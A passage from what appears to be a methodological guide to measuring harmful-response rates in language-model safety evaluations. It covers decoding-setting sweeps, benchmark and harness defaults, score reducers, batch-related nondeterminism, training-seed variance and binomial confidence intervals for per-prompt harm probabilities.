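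The greedy labels were much less reliable for comparing models prompt by prompt. The three models' labels were not all the same for 64% of prompts. To estimate how much of this disagreement could be due to chance, Luo and colleagues shuffled the 15 sampled responses to each prompt among the models, which removes any real difference between them. When they then compared one response per model, the labels still disagreed on 54% of prompts on average. By their calculation, sampling noise alone would produce about 85% of the disagreement in the greedy labels. This figure is approximate because the 64% comes from greedy responses and the 54% from responses sampled at temperature 1.0.

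When they checked whether each model had produced harm at least once in five responses, the models disagreed on 81% of prompts, compared with 29% after shuffling. The models did differ, and a statistical test had detected this even from the greedy labels. But the differences in safety that those labels showed on individual prompts were mostly noise.

A greedy run is therefore reasonable for extending a series of greedy scores, for quickly checking that a new version of a model hasn't become much worse, or for evaluating a product that always uses greedy decoding. It is a poor way to predict what users will get by retrying or to support claims about individual prompts. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding to keep costs down can check that choice by sampling five responses to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts at the recommended settings. If the average score of these responses differs clearly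 from the greedy average on the same prompts, the greedy score is not a safe substitute for the sampled one.

### Designing a sweep

A sweep should cover the settings that users can change. If a hosted service fixes the temperature, results at other temperatures don't apply to its users. Where users can change every setting, evaluators should test temperature first and truncation second, because temperature had the largest effect in the study of reasoning models. The length limit should stay constant and be high enough for the model to finish its answers. Evaluators shouldn't search for the worst seed, because differences between seeds are due to chance.

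The simplest sweep changes one setting at a time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, which studied whether models can generate random numbers, not safety, used this approach with Qwen3. Starting from the recommended settings, it tested seven temperatures, eight values of top-p and six of top-k, holding the other two settings fixed each time. This covers 20 of the 336 possible combinations.

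Varying one setting at a time can mislead because decoding settings interact. In the two-token example, top-p at 0.95 reduces the chance of compliance from 3% to zero at temperature 1.0 but has no effect at 1.5. An evaluator who tested top-p only at temperature 1.0 would wrongly conclude that it always prevents compliance. Similarly, if harm doesn't rise with temperature when top-k is fixed at 20, it might still rise when a user removes that limit.

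A small grid can test the most important interaction, between temperature and truncation, without 336 settings. For a Qwen3 model, an evaluator could test three temperatures (0.6, 1.0 and 1.5), each with the recommended truncation values and with no truncation, and add one greedy run. Greedy decoding needs only one run because the truncation rules always keep the most probable token. With 300 prompts and one response per prompt at each setting, these seven settings produce 2,100 responses.

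This first pass is meant to find the settings that deserve more attention. The evaluator can then draw ten new responses per prompt at the recommended settings and at the two settings with the highest rates, which adds 9,000 responses and brings the total to 11,100. That is a little over half of the 21,000 needed to draw ten responses per prompt at all seven settings.

Several precautions make the screen more informative:

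- Use the same prompts and the same judge at every setting, so that neither can cause a difference between settings.
- Record incoherent responses separately. Otherwise, a model that produces more nonsense at high temperature may look safer or more dangerous, depending on how the judge labels nonsense.
- Add intermediate temperatures if the rate jumps between two neighbouring values. A sweep that stopped at 0.8 would have missed the sharp rise in the study of reasoning models.
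- Draw several responses per prompt if the evaluation concerns users who retry, and pick the worst settings by their at-least-one-in-k rate.

### Why the worst setting looks worse than it is

Choosing the setting with the highest measured rate introduces a bias, because bad luck helps a setting to come out on top. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 settings with 300 prompts and one response per prompt. Suppose also that the settings make no difference, and every prompt has a harm probability of 2% at all of them. The standard error of each measured rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is

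$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{300}} \approx 0.81 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the largest of 12 lies on average 1.63 standard errors above the true value:

$$2\% + 1.63 \times 0.81\% \approx 3.3\%$$

An exact binomial calculation gives an average of 3.4% for the highest of the 12 rates, or about ten harmful responses where the evaluator should expect six. The lowest rate averages 0.8%. A careless evaluator could therefore report that the worst setting was four times as dangerous as the best when all 12 were equally dangerous.

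Testing more settings increases the bias, and with 50 settings the expected maximum rises to about 3.8%. Drawing more responses reduces it. With ten responses per prompt at each of the 12 settings, the expected maximum would fall to about 2.4%. The bias also depends on how harmful responses are distributed across prompts. If six of the 300 prompts always produced harmful responses and the rest never did, every setting would score exactly 2% and there would be no bias.

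Measuring the chosen setting again with new seeds and reporting only the new responses removes this bias. The expected result is then 2% again, and with ten new responses per prompt, the standard error is about 0.26 percentage points. Including the old responses would bring back part of the bias. For example, if the evaluator drew one new response per prompt and averaged the new result with the screening result, the expected rate would be about 2.7%.

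New responses correct an inflated rate, but the screen may still have picked the wrong setting. If one of the 12 settings has a true harm rate of 5% and the other 11 have 2%, the screen will rank the worst setting alone in first place about 86% of the time. If the worst setting's true rate is only 3%, this falls to about 31%. Carrying two or three settings forward reduces the risk of discarding the worst one. The evaluator should then publish the new rates for all of them, since reporting only the highest would reintroduce a small bias.

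The chosen setting may also happen to do badly on those particular 300 prompts, so a claim about harmful requests in general needs new prompts as well.

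## Checking what the benchmark harness does by default

An evaluator who has chosen decoding settings still has to make sure that the model receives them. The benchmark comes with its own settings, the harness fills in any values left blank, and the server running the model may supply others. A mismatch at any of these stages rarely stops the run, so the evaluator usually still gets a score, but under different settings from the ones planned.

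### What the benchmarks specify

Benchmark builders fix their settings mainly so that scores can be compared. *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* both chose theirs for reasons unrelated to the settings that users get. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier red-teaming papers, and offered *HarmBench*, with 510 harmful behaviours and a standard procedure, as a replacement. They assume greedy decoding because it makes evaluation cheaper. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose temperature 0 for *JailbreakBench*, a set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that others could reproduce their results.

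The table gives the published defaults of three benchmarks and two general-purpose harnesses. The harnesses leave more settings to each task, the file or program that defines one benchmark within the harness.

| Benchmark or harness | Temperature | Responses per prompt | Length limit | Judge | How repeats are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024 paper) | Greedy | 1 | 512 tokens | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, with a separate text-matching method for copyright | No repeats |
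| JailbreakBench (2024 paper) | 0 | 1 | 150 tokens | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt | No repeats |
| SORRY-Bench (2024 paper) | 0.7, with top-p 1.0 | 1 | 1,024 tokens | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | No repeats |
| lm-evaluation-harness (2025 code, June 2026 documentation) | Greedy if the task sets no generation arguments | 1 | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Only the first counts |
| Inspect (2026 documentation) | Depends on the task and the run | 1 | Depends on the task and the run | Depends on the task, and the run can replace it | Mean |

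AIR-Bench is a benchmark built on a detailed list of risk categories, and HELM is a broad evaluation framework from Stanford. According to Broadwater, evaluations with either typically draw one response per prompt at fixed settings, often at temperature 0. When he imitated a standard AIR-Bench run, however, he drew three responses per prompt to reduce noise and scored each as 0, 0.5 or 1. His version and an ordinary run could therefore give different results under the same benchmark name. His account is also second-hand, so anyone comparing a new score with a published one should look up the settings of the published run.

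Mazeika and colleagues' definition of the ASR shows where some of these choices enter:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the harmful behaviour, $g$ is the method that produces the test prompts $x_i$, $f_T$ is the model generating $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The length limit $T$ is part of the definition, so changing it changes the quantity measured. $N$ is the number of different prompts written for one behaviour, and each prompt gets only one greedy response. Ten test cases per behaviour are therefore ten different prompts, not ten samples of one prompt.

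The system prompt also differs between benchmarks, and sometimes between models within one benchmark. Xie and colleagues mostly used none. Chao and colleagues gave Llama 2 a system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Their prompt for Vicuna, another open-weight model, only describes a helpful and polite assistant. With these prompts, one attack method succeeded on 69% of requests with Vicuna and on none with Llama 2. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. The models differ in their training as well, so these results can't isolate the effect of the system prompt. They apply to each model with its system prompt, and an evaluator who runs Llama 2 without one is testing a different setup.

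### Defaults inside the harness

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which many researchers use to run benchmarks. In the 2025 code, text-generation tasks use greedy decoding by default if they specify no generation arguments. If the task file contains any generation argument, even just a length limit, this default no longer applies, and the temperature depends on the code that connects the harness to the model. Someone who adds a length limit only to allow longer answers should therefore check that the temperature hasn't changed too.

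Other harnesses also default to temperature 0. Hugging Face's August 2025 *Lighteval documentation* lists it as the default for generation, with top-p, top-k, min-p, the seed and the maximum number of new tokens unset.

By default, lm-evaluation-harness collects one response to each prompt, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*. If an evaluator raises the number of repeats to 64, the harness collects 64 responses to each prompt but scores only the first, because the default rule for combining repeats is `take_first`, as EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* explains. To use all 64, the evaluator has to request `mean` or `pass_at_k`. Even that may not be enough if the task also has a `take_first` filter, since filters run before scoring and would leave only one response to score.

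In a comment in the 2025 code, a developer proposes that the harness override repeats under greedy decoding to save time and computing power, but the code doesn't do this.

Another default is the chat template, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message begins and ends. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* documents a Python function that runs evaluations without a template or system prompt unless the user supplies them. This suits models that only continue text, but chat models learned to refuse requests presented in their own template. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the format markers raised the share of unsafe requests answered by 7 to 30 percentage points for Llama 2 and Gemma models, though Llama 3 models were robust to the change. These increases are larger than most of the temperature effects in the previous section.

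The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a harness designed for safety evaluations. Settings can come from the task's own code, the call that starts the evaluation or the command line. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* includes an example command that sets the temperature to 0, the length limit to 4,096 tokens and the number of repeated runs to five, and replaces the grading model. Two people can therefore run the same named task with different grading models.

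### Settings that change on the way to the model

Many open-weight models come with a generation file that lists the developer's recommended decoding settings. vLLM, a widely used program for serving such models, applies that file by default, according to a July 2025 copy of its *Generative Models*. An evaluator who leaves the temperature unset may therefore get the developer's value, but if the harness fills in 0, the same server will use greedy decoding.

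Partly specified settings are harder to notice. Modular, a company that makes a competing server, documents the order of priority, which the server applies to each setting separately: the user's values, then the values in the model's generation file, then the server's own defaults. If an evaluator sets only the temperature, to 1.0, and the file contains the values recommended for Qwen3, which include top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, the model will run at temperature 1.0 with both truncation rules active. Truncation removed all compliance from the two-token example at that temperature, so the evaluator could report a reassuring result for unrestricted sampling without having tested it. Sending every setting explicitly, including the values that switch truncation off, prevents this.

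The generation file can also include a length limit. Modular's example sets it to 512 new tokens, which would apply whenever the user didn't specify a limit.

With hosted models, evaluators may also request a setting and not get it. Some APIs for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't let users choose the temperature. An error would alert the evaluator, but if the API accepts the request and ignores the value, the log will record the requested temperature, such as 0, even though the provider sampled at a different one. Intermediate software can cause the same mismatch. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Configuration Parameters* describes a common set of parameters for several harnesses, but not every harness uses all of them, and an unused parameter only triggers a warning.

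A short test shows whether the temperature setting reaches the model. The evaluator asks for something harmless and open-ended, such as a four-line poem about a harbour, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 1.0. The poems should be nearly identical in the first set and different in the second. If both sets are equally varied, the setting probably isn't reaching the model. A factual question with a one-word answer is a poor choice for this test, because the answer may be the same at any temperature.

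If the provider fixes the temperature, the evaluator should report the setting as "provider's default, not adjustable" and draw several responses per prompt. A single response would be one random draw, even if the benchmark specifies a deterministic run.

Whether a model is hosted or run locally matters less. Chao and colleagues compared the two for some open-weight models and found differences in ASR of at most 1 to 3 percentage points. They accept both but prefer local runs, and they record the type and date of the run with each leaderboard entry.

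### Length limits and stop rules

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a simple text-matching rule like those used in earlier papers. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens and developed a judge that was less sensitive to the number of tokens.

A short token limit can make measured harm too high or too low, depending on the judge. A rule that counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success will tend to overstate harm, because the response may be cut off before the refusal. A judge that looks for harmful content will tend to understate harm, because the harmful part may be cut off. With JailbreakBench's limit of 150 tokens, a model that begins with two paragraphs of warnings could run out of space before its first useful instruction. The same response would fit easily within SORRY-Bench's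 1,024 tokens.

Stop rules can cut a response even earlier. In the 2025 code of lm-evaluation-harness, if a generation task doesn't specify its own stop text, generation stops at the text that separates worked examples in a prompt, which is a blank line by default. This suits benchmarks with one-line answers, but a chat model often writes an introductory sentence, leaves a blank line and then starts a list. If the rule applies, the judge sees only the introduction. A response that opens with a disclaimer and continues with detailed instructions would look like a refusal, and raising the length limit wouldn't fix this.

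If the length limit covers both a reasoning model's reasoning and its answer, the model may reach the limit before it begins to answer. The harness will then record an empty or unfinished response, which a judge may well label safe. The evaluator also has to decide whether the judge should see the reasoning, since it might contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out. The release notes for EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (May 2026) mention an option, added in July 2025, to remove reasoning from the output. Switching it on or off can change the text the judge receives without changing the model.

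Most servers report why each response ended, including whether it hit the token limit. If more than a few per cent of responses did, the evaluator can rerun those prompts with double the limit and check whether the labels change.

### How repeated responses become one score

Inspect calls each repeated run through the test set an epoch. With five epochs, every prompt gets five scored responses, and a reducer combines their scores into one. The metric, such as the average over all prompts, normally uses only these combined scores. The default reducer is the mean, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*.

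Suppose that the judge gives 1 to a harmful response and 0 to a safe one, and that five responses to one prompt score 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The result depends entirely on the reducer:

| Reducer | Rule | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` | Average of all scores | 0.2 |
| `mode` | Most common score | 0 |
| `majority` | Score held by more than half of the responses | 0 |
| `max` | Highest score | 1 |
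| `at_least_1` | 1 if at least one response scores 1 | 1 |
| `at_least_5` | 1 if at least five responses score 1 | 0 |
| `pass_at_2` | Estimated chance of at least one 1 in two attempts | 0.4 |
| `pass_at_5` | The same for five attempts | 1 |
| `pass_k_5` | Estimated chance that all five attempts score 1 | 0 |

For comparison, the `take_first` rule in lm-evaluation-harness would give 0.

If all 100 prompts in a test set scored like this one, the reported harm rate would be 20% with the mean, 0% with the majority and 100% with the maximum. The mean estimates the average harm rate, and the maximum gives the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 5 samples. A majority vote measures neither. It can show whether a model usually gets a question right, but in a safety evaluation it removes the occasional failures that repeated sampling is meant to find.

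The `pass_at_k` reducer uses a formula from research on code generation. If $c$ of $n$ responses score 1, the estimated chance of at least one such response in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n = 5$, $c = 1$ and $k = 2$, there are ten ways to choose two of the five responses, and six of those pairs avoid the harmful one, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Someone who wants to know whether at least one of five responses was harmful might misread the name `at_least_5` and choose that metric, which requires all five to be harmful.

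The number of epochs changes the expected value of some reducers but not others. For a prompt with a harm probability of 5%, the maximum has a 23% chance of being 1 with five epochs and a 64% chance with 20. The expected value of `pass_at_5` is 23% in both cases, and the extra responses only make the estimate more precise. An evaluator comparing a five-epoch run with a 20-epoch run should use `pass_at_5` for both.

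These readings assume that 1 means harmful. Many tasks give 1 for a correct response, and in a refusal test the correct response is a refusal. The same five responses then score 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The maximum and `pass_at_5` are both still 1, but now they show only that the model refused at least once. The evaluator needs `pass_k_5` to check whether the model refused all five times. It is 0 here because one response was not a refusal.

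Some judges give partial credit, such as StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1. The mean and maximum still work with these scores, but "at least one harmful response" has no meaning until the evaluator chooses the score at which a response counts as harmful. With three labels, there can also be no majority. If two responses are refusals, two give partial help and one complies in full, no label covers more than half of them, and Inspect's majority reducer leaves the prompt unscored. The most unstable prompts are the most likely to be left out of the result this way.

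Several features of Inspect can lead a reader to expect one reducer and get another:

- Changing only the number of epochs keeps the task's reducer. If the task's author chose five epochs and the mode, a user who asks for 20 epochs on the command line gets the mode of 20. Replacing the reducer takes a second option, `--epochs-reducer`.
- A task can use several reducers at once, but Inspect shows a single headline number in its log listing. By default this is the first metric of the first score, so a run that computes both the mean and `pass_at_5` may display only the mean. The evaluator can name a different headline, but if the name doesn't match any result, Inspect logs a warning and returns to the default.
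- Reducers combine the main scores but not the additional information stored with them, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns. Inspect keeps that information from the first epoch only. A custom metric that reads its scores from there would see 0 for the example prompt and miss the harmful third response.
- When several judges label the same response, a separate reducer combines their labels first. In UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers*, the example uses a majority vote. If one judge in three labels a response harmful, the vote makes it safe, and even a later maximum over five epochs won't recover the minority label.

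### Reading the results in a system card

Developers often release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and safety test results. Readers of the card can't inspect the harness, so they depend on the developer to disclose the decoding settings, the number of responses per prompt and the rule for combining those responses into a score. "99% safe" could mean that 1% of all responses were harmful, or that 1% of prompts produced a harmful response in a majority of runs. In the second case, the share of harmful responses could be much higher than 1%.

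Results are more informative when reported at several attempt counts. A steep rise between one attempt and ten suggests that the risk is spread over many test cases, as with model A, while a small rise suggests that a few cases almost always fail, as with model B. The developer also needs to explain what counts as an attempt. Resending one prompt ten times measures sampling variance, whereas trying ten different prompts also measures the attacker's skill at finding a good one.

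### Checks to make before a run

A pilot with about 20 prompts will expose most of these problems at little cost. Before starting the full run, the evaluator should:

- Save one complete request as the server receives it, and check the chat template, the system prompt, the stop text and every decoding setting. The task file alone is not enough, because later stages can add to it.
- Set temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and the length limit explicitly, even where the default happens to be right, and run the poem test to confirm that the temperature takes effect.
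- Count the responses stored for each prompt. Broadwater did this before calculating any failure rates, and confirmed that every combination of prompt and temperature in his first experiment had exactly 100 separate samples.
- Read the last lines of the pilot responses and check why each one ended, looking for answers that stop after an introduction.
- Feed the scores 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 through the scoring code and confirm that the headline number is the one the evaluation is supposed to report. Repeat this with 1 and 0 exchanged if the task rewards refusals.
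- Look up the judge's model, prompt and temperature separately, since the settings chosen for the model under test may not apply to it.

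## Making the run repeatable

Even when the server receives every setting correctly, two greedy runs can give different responses to the same prompt. A label may then change from safe to harmful although the model and settings are the same. This variation comes from the way computers add numbers, and evaluators can remove much of it if they accept slower runs.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

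Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

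The order of additions inside a model depends on its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor (GPU). This order can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together to save time. A kernel may split a long sum into pieces when the batch is small, to keep the whole GPU busy, but add the same numbers in a single pass when the batch is large.

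Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies changes in batch size as the main reason greedy responses vary. When the company's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, they got exactly the same numbers each time, even though the GPU's parallel cores can finish their work in an unpredictable order. Many engineers had blamed that order for the variation. The numbers did change with the batch size, which on a shared server depends on how many other people are sending requests. A user can neither see nor control this.

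Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each run, so the model computes every later token from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

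Hardware can also change the results, even with greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with 9.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Reasoning models write much longer texts, and the probabilities of their top two tokens are often close, so their outputs have more chances to diverge. In FP32, both standard deviations fell to zero.

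Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable run. Greedy decoding makes no random draws for a seed to control, and above temperature 0 the same seed can still produce a different token if the probabilities shift slightly between runs.

### How often the safety label changes

Most changes in wording don't change the safety label. Larsen compared the five greedy responses to each prompt and found that all five were identical down to the last byte for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet the label changed for fewer than one prompt in ten with either model. A likely reason is that the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses, before many near-ties can arise.

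*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, directly tests whether batching changes labels by giving a model the same prompt under different batch conditions at temperature 0. It includes ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions alongside the safety prompts, because batching might disturb all answers equally.

In the first of Kadadekar's four studies, manual review removed most of the evidence that batching affects safety more than other behaviour. The study used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Labels changed for 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of capability items. Kadadekar read 63 of the candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real. In most of the others, the model had reworded a refusal and the automatic scorer had misread it. The corrected safety rate is about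 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate. Only one person reviewed the responses, so the correction is rough.

A second study, with 15 models, also found no general difference, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. Most changes were in the safer direction, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The share of a model's responses whose wording changed predicted its rate, with a correlation of 0.91, so an evaluator can screen a model by comparing texts before labeling any of them. The kind of safety training a model had received didn't predict its rate. These rates come from automatic scoring and may be inflated in the same way as the first study's.

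The third study tested whether the content of other people's requests in the batch matters. It found no overall effect, but could have detected only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 labels that changed direction, 28 became less safe. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so a small harmful effect remains possible.

In the fourth study, Kadadekar took 55 items whose labels had changed before and reran them on vLLM. With the ordinary kernels, 22 labels changed. With kernels designed to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, no labels or texts changed. This links the changes to the kernels, at least for three small models on one type of GPU. The result can't be used to estimate how common the changes are, because Kadadekar chose items that were known to be unstable.

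### What deterministic kernels cost and guarantee

Batch-invariant kernels give the same result at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used them to generate 1,000 identical texts about Feynman, but they were slower. A test job that took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another program for serving models.

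The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a batch of 11 simultaneous requests lost 56% of its speed when just one of them needed deterministic output, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels. An evaluator who wants this mode should run it on a separate server.

In vLLM, setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` before starting the server turns on batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* says the feature is in beta and lists the models its developers have tested it on.

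That list matters because the mode doesn't work equally well for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether next-token scores stayed bit-for-bit identical when the server changed the batch, split up a long prompt or reused stored work from an earlier request. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, with the same attention kernels, it passed only 193 of the 296 comparisons between batches and none of the 90 that split up the prompt. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the text, but the evaluator can no longer count on identical responses.

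Evaluators can test the mode by sending 50 prompts at temperature 0, first one at a time and then all together, and comparing the texts. Even if every pair matches, the result holds only for that installation. Qin and colleagues' system passed every comparison on seven models, but it doesn't guarantee the same scores on other hardware, in another number format or with another compiler version.

Alternatively, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. It makes rounding errors much smaller, so they change the choice between nearly tied tokens less often, but the order of additions can still vary. FP32 is also slower, and if the product runs in BF16, the evaluator is testing a slightly different system.

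### When the model itself comes from a random process

Deterministic kernels can't remove variation that arose during training. In the workshop paper *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two existing models, meaning they trained them further on new examples. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a Mistral model with 7 billion, and two harmless, general-purpose datasets. They repeated each training run with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested each saved version on the 440 SORRY-Bench instructions.

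Fine-tuning made the models much more likely to answer unsafe requests, but the size of the increase depended on chance. The widest range was at temperature 0.7, where Llama models trained by the same recipe with different seeds answered 73% to 82% of the requests. That range includes chance from both training and sampling responses. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

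The nine-point gap corresponds to about 40 instructions. At a score near 78%, random sampling of the responses gives a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{440}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the highest and lowest of five repeated tests of one model would differ by at most 4.6 points on average. The observed gap is about twice that, which suggests that the training seed contributed. But it is also the largest of many gaps, and the largest is always partly luck. Fraser and colleagues attribute all the variation at temperature 0 to the training seed. That assumes that greedy decoding repeats exactly, which Larsen's results make doubtful.

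The choice of training seed could also have changed a conclusion about decoding settings. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five training seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have found the opposite.

A developer who wants to know whether one fine-tuned model is safe needs to test only that model, several times, but someone who claims that a training method preserves safety needs to test several models trained with different seeds. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to accept fewer models in exchange for more repeats. Repeats also have limits, since *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge.

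### What to log

Larsen published the engine version (vLLM 0.6.3), the GPU type, the batch size of 32 and the fact that no special determinism options were on. Such a record lets others build a similar set-up, though it can't guarantee the same texts. Even the batch size is less definite than it looks, because fewer requests run together as responses finish. A useful log contains:

- The exact version of the model and its number format, including any quantisation, which compresses the model by storing its parameters less precisely. Kadadekar reports much larger effects from quantisation than from batching, so this entry matters more than the batch size.
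- The serving program and its version, the attention kernels it uses, and any determinism options, even if they are off.
- The type and number of GPUs, the batch limit, and whether the server reuses stored work when prompts begin with the same text.
- The seed of every response.
- The full text of every response, so that others can label it again even if they can't reproduce it.

An evaluator using a hosted model has no access to most of these details but can still log the provider, the model version and the time of each request.

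When an evaluator samples each prompt repeatedly, each repeat needs its own seed. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the same prompt with the same seed always gives the same response, even above temperature 0. If the harness sends seed 42 with all ten requests for a prompt, it will collect the same response ten times, and the result will look far more certain than it is.

### When determinism is worth the cost

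Whether batching noise matters depends on the size of the difference an evaluator wants to detect. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts greedily, and 1% of each model's labels would change if the run were repeated, equally often in each direction. This adds a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points to the difference between their scores. Noise of that size could produce a half-point gap between the models, but not a five-point gap.

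Deterministic kernels are most useful for comparing two versions of a model prompt by prompt. If 12 labels change after a developer updates a model, the developer can't tell with ordinary kernels whether the update or the batch changed them. If deterministic kernels pass the 50-prompt test on both versions, the developer can rule out batching as the cause. These kernels are also worth using to find out why one response differed, or when an outside auditor has to reproduce a run on the same equipment.

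A repeatable result can still be arbitrary. If two tokens are nearly tied, a model running with deterministic kernels will produce the same one every time on one GPU, but it might consistently produce the other on a different GPU. Getting the same half-point gap between two models on every run therefore doesn't show that the gap is meaningful.

When estimating a harm rate, running more samples is usually a better use of time than making each run deterministic. At SGLang's average slowdown, three deterministic runs take as long as four ordinary ones, and the fourth run reduces both batching noise and the much larger noise from random sampling. Yuan and colleagues also prefer several sampled runs with error bars when there is enough computing power. The repeats should use the real product's batch settings, as Kadadekar recommends. With a hosted model, the evaluator should also spread them over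 different times of day, because requests sent within the same minute may all run at a similar batch size.

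## Estimating each prompt's harm probability from repeated samples

Once an evaluator has fixed the decoding settings and checked that the model receives them, they can estimate a prompt's harm probability by sampling repeated responses. If $c$ of $n$ responses are harmful, the estimate is $c/n$. This estimate is correct on average but can be far off when $n$ is small, so the evaluator also needs a range of plausible values. The calculations here assume the judge's labels are correct, and a later section covers the judge's errors.

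If a prompt has harm probability $p$, the binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly $c$ harmful responses:

$$\Pr(c) = \binom{n}{c}\, p^c (1-p)^{n-c}$$

The formula requires independent responses, all with the same $p$, and a value of $n$ that the evaluator chose in advance. Software that stops sampling a prompt at the first harmful response violates the last condition. For a prompt with a 5% harm probability, the resulting estimate, 1 divided by the number of responses drawn, is nearly 16% on average.

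### The range for a single prompt

Suppose all 20 responses to a prompt are safe. The estimate is zero, but a prompt with a small harm probability would often produce the same result. The chance of $n$ safe responses is $(1-p)^n$, so the largest $p$ that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all n sampled responses to a prompt are safe, the 95% upper bound on its harm probability is approximately 3/n. This approximation is called the **rule of three**, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 safe responses, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%, so the prompt could still produce harm about one time in seven. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 responses, all of them safe.

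When some responses are harmful, many evaluators use the normal approximation, $c/n$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no harmful responses it gives a range of zero width, as if the evaluator knew that the prompt was perfectly safe. Two older methods avoid this. The **Clopper–Pearson interval** is also called exact because it uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower limit is the value of $p$ at which $c$ or more harmful responses would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the value at which $c$ or fewer would. The **Wilson interval** is an approximation that pulls the estimate towards one half:

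$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{c}{n},\; z = 1.96$$

Another option is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, updates on the responses, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

| 95% interval | 0 harmful of 20 | 3 harmful of 16 |
|---|---|---|
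| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 37.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 6.6% to 43.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 4.0% to 45.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 6.8% to 43.4% |

The upper limits for 0 of 20 exceed 13.9% because these intervals allow a 2.5% error on each side, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% on the upper side. With 3 failures in 16 samples, the evaluator can't tell a prompt that fails once in 25 attempts from one that fails almost half the time.

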